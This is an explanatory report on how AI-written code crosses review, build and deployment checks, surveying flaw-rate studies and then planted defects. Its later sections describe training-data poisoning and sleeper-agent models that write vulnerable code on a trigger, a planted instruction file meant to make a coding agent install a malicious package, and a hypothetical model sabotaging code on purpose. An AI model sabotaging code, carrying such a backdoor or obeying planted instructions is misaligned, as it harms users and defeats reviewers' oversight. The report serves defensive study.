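# Trust boundaries for AI-written code entering production systems

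## How a change reaches production and where trust is decided

In computer security, a trust boundary is a point in a system where something from a less trusted source must pass a check before anyone relies on it. Organisations that run software usually have several such points between a proposed change and production, the live systems that users and their data depend on. Somebody writes a change, tools test it, and a colleague reads it before it reaches customers. Most of these checks date from a time when people wrote all the code, but AI models now write a large share of it.

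The share of code written by AI varies by company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production codebase in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% figure measures code, though a widely shared post presented it as a claim about engineers "moving to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects the post and traces the figure to a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark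 of the Anthropic Institute.

Both companies sell coding models and are describing their own code, so their figures don't represent the industry. Snap reports 65%, according to the DevOps.com article *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI Generated*. Nobody has measured the share across all firms, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes. The closest figure comes from a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025, but that category is looser and the respondents were guessing about their own work. Measuring by share of code also gives a thousand routine lines more weight than the one line that opens a database to the internet, so it doesn't show what share of the decisions AI made.

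### The path of a change

At a hypothetical company that bills customers through its website, someone on the product team writes a request to let customers download their invoices. The request goes to a coding agent, an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no human help.

The agent writes a draft in its own copy of the code, where its changes don't affect anyone yet. The draft adds a web endpoint, an address on the company's server that a customer's browser can call to download an invoice. It widens a permission on the cloud storage that holds the invoices, because the web server could not read them before. It also fills in a database column that records where each invoice's file is.

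All of this works, but the agent didn't make the endpoint check that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. The endpoint checks only that the person has logged in. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, because anyone with an account can read a stranger's bill by changing the invoice number in the address.

The agent now opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes submitted for checking before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. The pull request shows the old and new versions of each file side by side or line by line, with room for comments. Opening it starts the automated checks. Some are tests, which run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Others perform static analysis, examining the code for known kinds of flaw without running it. Each required check is a gate that the change must pass before promotion,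 which means moving one stage closer to production.

The change then goes to review. Traditionally, a colleague of the author reads it, asks questions and either approves it or sends it back. Many teams now also use an AI reviewer, a model that comments on a proposed change, blocks it or approves it. After approval, somebody merges the change, and everyone else's work then builds on it.

A build turns merged code from text into something a server can run. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on secure and reliable systems, defines a build broadly as any transformation of input artifacts into output artifacts, where an artifact is any piece of data, such as a file or a package. By this definition, a test is a build whose output is "pass" or "fail". A deployment assigns an artifact to an environment, so the same package can go first to a test environment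 and later to production. Many companies finish with a staged release, giving the change to a small share of users or machines first and to more only if nothing goes wrong.

Real pipelines are messier than this. Spradlin and colleagues put the tests after the build, while teams that use pull requests usually run a trial build and its tests before the merge, then build again afterwards. The code running on the servers can therefore differ from the code the reviewer read. An engineer who builds on a personal machine can pick up the wrong version or include unreviewed edits. Worse, if someone can deploy straight to production, the earlier gates offer little protection. Spradlin and colleagues therefore want production to reject any artifact that arrives without proof that it went through the proper steps, with an emergency override that sets off an alarm.

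### Code, configuration and data

Of the three parts of the invoice change, only the endpoint is certain to travel the whole path.

The storage permission is configuration, a setting that determines how software behaves or who can access what. In some companies it sits in a file next to the code and goes through the same pull request. In others, an engineer or an agent with the right credentials changes it directly in the cloud provider's control panel, and it takes effect within seconds. Changing it this way is risky because a single option can dramatically alter what a system does, whereas code usually changes in small increments with review and testing. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* illustrates this contrast with one bad firewall rule. A bad setting can also cause an outage without any attacker involved.

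Spradlin and colleagues recommend giving configuration the same version control, review and testing as code, but concede that this is much rarer in practice. They write that engineers who would never build a production program from a modified copy on their own machine may deploy a configuration change without saving it anywhere or showing it to anyone. Their list of threats includes an attacker who changes the access rules of a cloud storage bucket to take data out. The invoice agent changes the same kind of setting for an innocent reason. They recommend letting only the deployment process change such settings, so that no person can change them by hand.

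If the agent changes the database column with a script in the pull request, a reviewer can read the script but not the million values it will write when it runs on the real records. If the agent instead runs a command against the live database, there is nothing to merge or build, and possibly nothing to review. The change is also harder to undo, because reverting the code doesn't restore overwritten values, which are lost unless somebody kept a copy.

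Splitting the change like this can hide what it does. The missing ownership check exposes invoices only because the wider permission lets the endpoint reach them. If one reviewer sees only the endpoint and another sees only the permission, both may miss the problem.

### Trust boundaries and the second person

Security engineers first used the idea of a trust boundary for running systems. The term dates back to at least 2003. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, it appears in the second edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code*, published that year, but not in the first edition, published a year earlier. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples that include the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the boundary between a user's programs and the core of the operating system. A call that crosses a trust boundary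 often needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes whether the caller may take the requested action. The system may also need to validate data that crosses the boundary, or block it.

In those terms, the invoice endpoint authenticates the customer but fails to authorise the request, which is a fault at a boundary in the running system. The path to production also has boundaries. The most important is the merge, because afterwards other people rely on the code without looking at it again. The same kinds of check apply to a change at the merge: who submitted it, whether they had permission to, and whether the content is sound.

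For a long time, much of the trust in a change came from the first two supports. The first was the author, a known colleague whose name was on every change, who could lose their job, and who could explain a year later why a line was there. The second was separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Spradlin and colleagues treat code review as a case of this rule, under the name "multi-party authorization", in which no individual can submit a change alone. They say review must be mandatory, since an attacker will opt out of anything optional, and the reviewer must understand the change or ask the author about it, or review becomes rubber-stamping. Even then, the rule does not protect against two insiders who collude, or against an outsider who has taken over several accounts.

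GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that when pull requests began in 2008, the merge button stayed disabled until another developer approved the change. Spradlin and colleagues describe required approvals as a setting that a team configures, which is the safer assumption about any given codebase. GitHub holds that whoever presses "Merge" is responsible for the code, even if a model wrote it.

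That assigns responsibility, but it doesn't replace what a known author used to supply. A coding agent has no job to lose. It can answer a reviewer's question, but it generates the answer afresh, so the answer may not reflect how it produced the line. The person who requested the code may never have read it, in which case the reviewer is the first person to look at it instead of the second.

Reviewers also have more to look at. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed records of about 300 million events from 718 firms, using differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but review held back part of the gain. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This does not look like wholesale rubber-stamping, though averages can hide many cases of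 it.

Survey results are less encouraging. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The poll's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and would benefit from a shortage of reviewers. Still, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and people disagree about whether this counts as review by a second party.

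### What reading the source cannot establish

Even an excellent reviewer who reads every line of source code can still miss a backdoor (a deliberate flaw that gives its author hidden access or control). *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984), describes one that leaves no trace in any source code.

The argument depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler for the language C is written in C, so making a new version requires the old one. This lets a compiler carry information that its source no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example is a symbol for the "vertical tab" character. A programmer specifies once in the compiler's source that the symbol stands for character number 11, then compiles it. After that, the programmer can replace the number in the source with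 the symbol. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every future compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

Thompson then used the same technique to add a backdoor. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling this once and installing the doctored compiler, he could delete both alterations from the source. The clean source would still compile into a doctored compiler, which would still add the backdoor to the login program.

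Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He demonstrated the problem by planting a flaw in a compiler, but any program that handles other programs would have worked. The closer that program is to the hardware, the harder the flaw is to find.

Reading code is still useful, because the invoice flaw is visible in the source and a good reader could find it. But Thompson showed that a reviewer learns about the source text and needs separate evidence that the running program matches it. An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a partial defense against the compiler attack, described in a later doctoral dissertation. The defense is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler.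 A mismatch exposes the attack. Someone still needs grounds for trusting the second compiler, so the method moves the trust to a better place but doesn't remove the need for it.

In his lecture's subtitle, Thompson suggested that perhaps it matters more to trust the people who wrote the software. That is mostly not an option with a coding agent, because the agent is a program that handles programs, like the compiler. People can at least read the source code it produces, but nobody can review the underlying model's numerical weights line by line.

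### Four reasons a change may be bad

An AI-written change can be bad because of an honest mistake, a misunderstood request, a manipulated agent, or a model that acts against its users. A check that works well against one of these may be useless against another.

The forgotten ownership check described so far is an honest mistake. Such mistakes tend to follow familiar patterns and aren't deliberately hidden, so tests, static analysis and an attentive reader all have some chance of catching them.

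An agent can misunderstand a request and still write code without bugs. Suppose the product team used "customers" to mean the people who pay the bills, but the agent gave the download button to every employee of every client firm. The tests pass, particularly if the same agent wrote them from the same misreading. To notice the mistake, someone needs the request as well as the code, so they can compare the change with what the product team wanted.

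An attacker who can write to the support tickets, web pages or other people's code that an agent reads can manipulate it by planting instructions there. A planted sentence in a ticket might lead the agent to open the invoice storage to the internet. A reviewer may catch the result, but it is better to limit what the agent reads and which systems it can access. It also helps to record each change's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, with which tools and from which inputs.

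In the remaining case, the model omits the ownership check on purpose, without having been tricked, because its training has left it pursuing something its users do not want. Its explanation of the change is then poor evidence that the change is safe, and so is a favourable review from a copy of the same model. Useful checks have to be independent of the model, such as a different reviewer, tight permissions and monitoring of the agent's actions.

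Spradlin and colleagues design for human insiders "without regard to whether the insider is acting with malicious intent", which is sensible because the damage can be the same. They say review and automated testing significantly reduce the chance of accidental vulnerabilities, but for deliberate ones they claim only that review makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected.

A pull request may not show why an ownership check is missing. A mistake, an instruction in a ticket and a hostile model could all produce identical code, and adding one condition fixes the endpoint in every case. If the omission was a mistake, the team can more or less stop there, but if it was sabotage, the team has to review everything else the agent has touched.

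## How often AI-written code contains ordinary flaws

Ordinary flaws are honest mistakes, like the missing ownership check on the invoice endpoint. Researchers measure how often AI models make them in two ways. In a laboratory test, they give a model tasks that it can solve safely or unsafely, then count the unsafe answers. In a field study, they collect code submitted to real projects and count its flaws. The best-known laboratory test found flaws in about 45% of answers, while a large field study from September 2026 found something suspicious in 2.9% of coding agents' pull requests. Both figures can be right because the two methods measure different things.

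### Veracode's laboratory test

The 45% figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code. In each of the 80 tasks described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function (a small, named piece of a program) from a comment that describes what the function should do. The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Every task has a safe and an unsafe solution, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode runs its own static analysis tool on the answer, and the model fails the task if the tool finds a flaw.

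One of the four types is SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the program runs it as part of a database command. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser. Log injection lets an attacker write false entries into a system's records. The fourth type is the use of weak encryption.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives the latest results, from July. The average pass rate was 56%, almost the same as a year earlier, although nearly all the code now compiles. Among the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68% and Qwen3.7-max lowest at 50%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering,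 averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

Models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks. C# and JavaScript were in between, at 58% and 57% in the spring edition. The type of flaw mattered more. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the pass rate at 87% for encryption and 83% for SQL injection, but at 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A test with only the two easier types would have produced a headline of about 85%, and a test with only the harder two about 14%. So the famous figure depends heavily on Veracode's decision to give the four types equal weight. (The four rates average 49%, which is below the 56% headline, so Veracode evidently didn't calculate the breakdown and the headline over quite the same results.)

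Veracode attributes the gap to how much of the program a model has to take into account. A dangerous database command is usually visible in one line, and models have been trained on many warnings about such commands. Preventing cross-site scripting requires tracing where a piece of text came from and where it will end up, possibly several files away. That explanation seems right, but the scanner that checks the model's code needs the same context. If a function prints text that another part of the program would already have cleaned, a scanner that analyzes only the function may raise a false alarm.

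Veracode also benefits commercially from a high failure rate. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points this out, but adds that the company has run the same test in the same way for a year. The flat trend is therefore more reliable than the exact failure rate.

A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of scanner isn't the main reason for the high failure rate. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python prompts from a public collection of security-sensitive tasks and checked the answers with CodeQL and Bandit, which Veracode does not make. The scanners found no flaws in 31% to 54% of first drafts, depending on the model. That is worse than Veracode's result for Python, although the tasks were different and there were few of them.

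### Tests that attack the running program

Some academic benchmarks run the finished program, check that it works and then attack it, without relying on a scanner. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents this way, whereas Veracode tested models on their own.

The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, started with 150 vulnerabilities from real software. For each one, they removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. They did this at three sizes (a function or two, whole files, and a large part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code did its job and whether the original attack still worked. To check the attack tests, the researchers confirmed that the vulnerable code failed them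 and the repaired code passed.

The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best score for code that both worked and resisted attack, at 25.1%, and the other five scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. About 89% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers worked, but only about 28% of the working answers were safe.

One of Kimi-K3's attempts looked careful but produced insecure code. The agent had to rebuild part of a Java program that imports archives. It read eleven files, wrote and compiled 207 lines, then wrote its own tests and fixed a bug they revealed. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the agent had used a file parser in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode.

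Agents did best on memory safety, which mostly means not reading or writing outside the space set aside for some data. About 34% of those attempts produced code that both worked and was safe. The figure was 18% for access control, which includes the invoice flaw, and under 1% for preventing the program from revealing information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that a bounds check is part of writing code well, so a good agent includes it without being asked. Access control depends on policy, such as who may see an invoice, and the agent can't follow a policy that nobody has stated.

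These scores don't measure the flaw rate of everyday work. The researchers favoured difficult cases, and every scenario began with a flaw that had got into a real project, so the original human programmers had, in effect, scored zero. Agents may also have seen the old code in training. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project from memory, including its vulnerability, which wouldn't happen with an entirely new feature.

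AI-written code is secure much more often on an easier set of tasks. *BaxBench*, an older benchmark, has an AI model write the server side of a web application, then tests the application and attacks it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports one baseline run in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17, or 61% of the total, were also secure. That is more than twice the best score on the harder benchmark, although 28 applications is too few for a precise rate.

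The wording of the request matters too. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained 16 or 17 points, with almost no change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. The added sentence made little difference for withheld information, which fits the explanation about unstated policies.

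The code already in a project also affects how often agents write flawed code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked agents to fill in the missing code. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code 91% of the time in the safe version and 42% of the time in the unsafe one. All five agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the unsafe version, by an average of 35 percentage points. The effect was much smaller, about 8 points, when the neighbouring code was a separate web application that the agent didn't need to read.

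Twenty pairs is a small sample, and for these tasks "safe" meant only that the project built and one known attack no longer crashed it. Still, a swing from 91% to 42% on identical tasks means that a model doesn't have a single flaw rate that applies at every firm. Lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem, because the agents identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time when the researchers asked them to review their own flawed code.

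### What turns up in real projects

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub projects, of which five AI agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened 33,596 and people had opened 4,027. The security comparison covers only the 8,933 that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. Kraishan's software searched the lines added in those pull requests for text patterns linked to eight kinds of flaw, such as a password written directly into the code. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

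Much of that difference comes from passwords and similar secrets, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Rates also varied widely between agents, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people, so each had far more room for a flaw. Kraishan's software also analysed only 241 of them. Codex supplied more than half of the analysed agent pull requests, so the agents' 2.9% average largely reflects Codex's rate.

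These results don't show that agents write safer code than people. A suspicious text pattern doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the code, and a search for such patterns can't detect a missing check. The invoice endpoint would have counted as clean for that reason, and also because access control wasn't among the eight kinds of flaw. Patterns can also match harmless lines. An early version of one did, and it inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. When Kraishan compared pull requests of similar size, the density of suspicious patterns differed between agents and people only among the largest.

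The sample is also limited to public projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and only some of the agents' pull requests come from the same projects as the human ones. People chose which jobs to give the agents, and may have given them the simpler ones. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are well out of date.

Kraishan also looked at reverts, in which a team undoes a change after merging it. Within 90 days, teams had reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those written by people. The other three agents' rates were close to the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the file that each pull request altered most, so the figures omit rewrites that weren't described as reverts. Teams may also revert changes for reasons other than flaws.

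By contrast, a later analysis of the same underlying dataset found that agents' merged changes needed fixes more often than people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted the merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days. They used an AI judge to confirm that each fix corrected the earlier change, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. The rate was 3.68% for agents' changes and 2.34% for people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Codex had the highest fix rate in this study, although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's.

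The two results are compatible, since a team that finds a small bug will usually patch it and keep the rest of the change. The fixes are better evidence of ordinary mistakes, because the researchers tied each fix to the change it repaired. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) likewise found that AI-assisted changes were smaller than comparable human ones but needed more follow-up work. Neither study separates security flaws from other bugs, so neither refutes Kraishan's comparison of security patterns.

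More recent AI-written code has a similarly low rate of visible security flaws. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 AI-written commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 6,299 projects up to March 2026. They scanned the code before and after each commit to exclude older problems. About 1.7% of commits introduced a possible security issue. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues of all kinds by hand and found that 86% were real. Of the introduced issues, 22.7% were still detected in the latest version of the code. The study did not compare these commits with human-written ones.

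*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports a similar rate from a study in which researchers checked every scanner warning by hand. They ran several scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that GPT models had written for developers in real conversations, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of the pieces, or about 2%. They concluded that the code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers. The hand check removed false alarms but couldn't catch flaws that all the scanners had missed, and many of the pieces were incomplete.

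The rate is higher among pull requests that concern security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a scanner flagged 104 of 675 such pull requests, or 15.4%. By contrast, *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, those that drew no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. The second figure is based on net counts, so a pull request that removed one flaw and added another would count as unchanged.

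### Why 45% and 2.9% can both be right

| Study | What it counted | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Short tasks with a known unsafe solution | Veracode's own scanner | 44% flawed |
| Surikov | Security-sensitive Python tasks | Two other scanners | 46% to 69% flawed |
| Wu and colleagues | Rewrites of code that once had a vulnerability | Attacks on the running program | 25.1% working and safe (best model) |
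| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | Agents' pull requests about security | Scanner | 15.4% flagged |
| Kraishan | Agents' pull requests in three languages | Text patterns | 2.9% flagged |
| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* | Code from real conversations | Scanners, then a hand check | 2.1% flawed |
| Liu and colleagues | AI-written commits | Scanner, before and after | 1.7% flagged |

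The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Every Veracode task has a possible unsafe solution, which most real changes lack. An agent that rewords an error message or moves a button has little opportunity to create a vulnerability, but its pull request still counts in the total and lowers the average. The 15.4% for security-related changes fits this explanation, although that figure also came from a different detector.

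The percentages also depend on the unit counted, so comparing them makes little sense without stating that unit. Veracode counts functions, while Kraishan counts pull requests, which can contain many functions. A larger unit has more chances to include at least one flaw, so this difference alone should make Kraishan's field figure higher. An analysis by Schreiber and Tippe, cited by Surikov, counts files. It found a detectable flaw in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub.

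Human selection lowers the flaw rate in field studies. Laboratory studies count the model's first answer, but before a pull request exists, somebody has decided that the task suits an agent and may have discarded a poor draft or asked for corrections. None of these studies measures how many flaws this selection removes. It may remove few, because a missing check is easy to overlook in a program that works.

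The studies also differ in how they detect flaws. Wu and colleagues know which vulnerability used to be in the code and attack that exact spot. Veracode's scanner looks for a type of flaw that the task was designed to elicit. A pattern search through thousands of unrelated projects has no such guidance, and it will miss most flaws that depend on the program's purpose. It will also flag some harmless code, which partly offsets the undercount.

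A made-up example shows how these effects combine. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, of which 200 offer a chance to do something unsafe. If the agents choose badly 45% of the time, they write 90 flawed changes. The people running them notice and repair 27 before submission, which leaves 63. A detector that recognises a little under half of those flags 29, or 2.9% of all changes. Only the 45% comes from a study, and many other combinations of numbers would give the same result. In this example, the laboratory and field studies are both correct, and the real share of flawed changes is 6.3%, more than twice the share the detector flags.

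### Which figure to use for which decision

A firm choosing a model should use laboratory results, because every model gets the same tasks. Tests that run and attack the code are preferable to scanner verdicts, and the breakdown is more useful than the average. A bank that writes mostly Java learns more from Veracode's 30% for Java than from its 56% average. The surrounding code can change the results greatly, so the firm should also try the leading candidates on a few dozen tasks from its own codebase, with and without a sentence in the prompt asking for secure code.

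Laboratory figures are also the right ones for deciding whether a sensitive change can skip a check. If an agent is about to alter a login page or the permissions on stored invoices, the firm already knows that an unsafe solution exists. The 2.9% average is far too low an estimate for such changes because it includes trivial ones, such as reworded error messages. The exact risk is uncertain, but the laboratory evidence suggests a flaw is likely enough that working code alone doesn't justify merging a sensitive change.

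Field figures are better for planning the workload. A firm that merges 1,000 agent pull requests a month might initially expect about 37 to need a fix within 30 days, based on the rate from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. That rate comes from public projects and old agents, so the firm should replace it with its own once it has a few months of data.

Only studies with a human comparison group can help show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they work alongside, and those studies don't settle it. Kraishan found fewer suspicious patterns in agents' code, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more fixes afterwards, but both gaps were under two percentage points. Volume is probably the bigger concern for a firm, because if agents double the number of changes and the flaw rate stays the same, the number of flaws also doubles.

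No published figure gives the number of vulnerabilities that will reach a particular firm's customers. As The Next Web notes, Veracode measures how often models generate flaws, before any review or other safeguard. Kraishan's study counts patterns in pull requests, including some that nobody merged. To estimate that number, a firm has to trace each flaw it finds after release to the change that introduced it.

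## Planted defects and manipulated agents

The studies of ordinary flaws count accidental mistakes, which fall both where a company's checks are strong and where they are weak. An average catch rate (the share of flawed changes that a check detects) therefore describes the company's protection against them fairly well. It overstates the protection against planted defects, which are flaws put into code on purpose, because whoever plants one can look for the place where the checks are weakest.

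Suppose a company's checks catch 90% of the flaws in its well-tested code and 20% of those in the rest, and 80% of honest mistakes are in the well-tested code. The checks then catch 76% of honest mistakes overall, but only 20% of the defects an attacker plants in the less-tested code. Adding a second check may also help less than expected. If two independent checks each miss 24% of honest mistakes, only about 6% get past both, but an attacker looks for code that both checks handle badly.

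Real attackers have less freedom than this. They have to place the defect where it gives them something they want, and an outsider may not know which checks a company runs. Patience can make up for much of that, as shown in 2024 by the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils in 2021 and did useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and two versions from early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers.

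Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz Utils backdoor by accident about five weeks after the first of those releases, while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, though hardly any stable ones. Separation of duties had failed because one trusted insider could publish releases alone. The package that users downloaded also contained material missing from the public source code, and nobody routinely compared the two.

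Jia Tan had to earn trust first, but with AI-written code an attacker can work through something the company already trusts, such as the model, the text it reads or the tools around it.

### Tampered training data

AI models learn from text and code that companies gather from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish material that teaches a model a hidden behaviour, which researchers call poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much tampered text this takes. They came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

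The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

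Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. The new result contradicts this, at least for this simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for complex behaviours such as writing backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to teach. It also points out that attackers mostly struggle to get their documents into a training set, and needing fewer documents doesn't solve that problem.

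A poisoned behaviour may also fade with further training, but it doesn't always. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code under certain conditions, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues have since found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different hidden behaviour, in which a model switched from English to German. Because the two experiments tested different behaviours and used different kinds of further training, they don't establish how long a poisoned coding behaviour would last in a commercial model.

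These are all laboratory demonstrations, and nobody has publicly traced a backdoor in real software to poisoned training data. People can't inspect all the data a model learns from. Even the 13-billion-parameter models learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many to read. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably miss the planted behaviour, because they are unlikely to include the condition that triggers it.

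However, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that a released model's code became less secure in particular circumstances, with no known attacker involved. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, none of which had any bearing on the task, and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 answers.

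The model's code was vulnerable 19% of the time with no description and 27.2% of the time with one that mentioned a region the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but by its own figures it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. The model gave only 250 answers for each description, and CrowdStrike appears to have highlighted the most extreme of the 121 results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. An AI judge graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded. Still, several politically sensitive descriptions produced statistically significant increases, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

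CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application in a prompt with several sensitive references. The result looked finished and had a sign-up form, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Every repeated attempt had severe vulnerabilities, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. The missing login check resembles the missing ownership check on the invoice endpoint, and a reviewer who saw only the code would probably take it for carelessness.

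CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain subjects, and that these affected its code. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that omits the description would show the 19% but not the increase. CrowdStrike therefore recommends that companies test a model in the setting where they will use it.

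### Hostile text and invented packages

An attacker who can't influence a model's training may still be able to plant instructions in the text a coding agent reads. The user's instructions also reach the model as text, so the model can mistake a sentence in a file for a request from the user.

Attackers have already tried to exploit this. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file found in a Downloads folder. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file was written to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. This single file doesn't show how often agents obey such instructions.

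The case also shows why checks at the merge come too late for some attacks. Installing a package, which is a bundle of reusable code published by someone else, can immediately run that code on the developer's machine. The harm can happen before the agent opens a pull request, or even if it never opens one. The missing safeguard is a check between what the agent reads and what it does, such as a rule that a person must approve any new package, along with limits on what the agent can access.

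Agents can also install a malicious package without reading any hostile text, because models sometimes invent package names. If an attacker has registered the invented name, a developer or agent who follows the suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It is easy to attempt because PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, let anyone with an email address upload a package and don't review first-time uploads.

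Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers and looked up the packages they named. Depending on the model, between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist at the time. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

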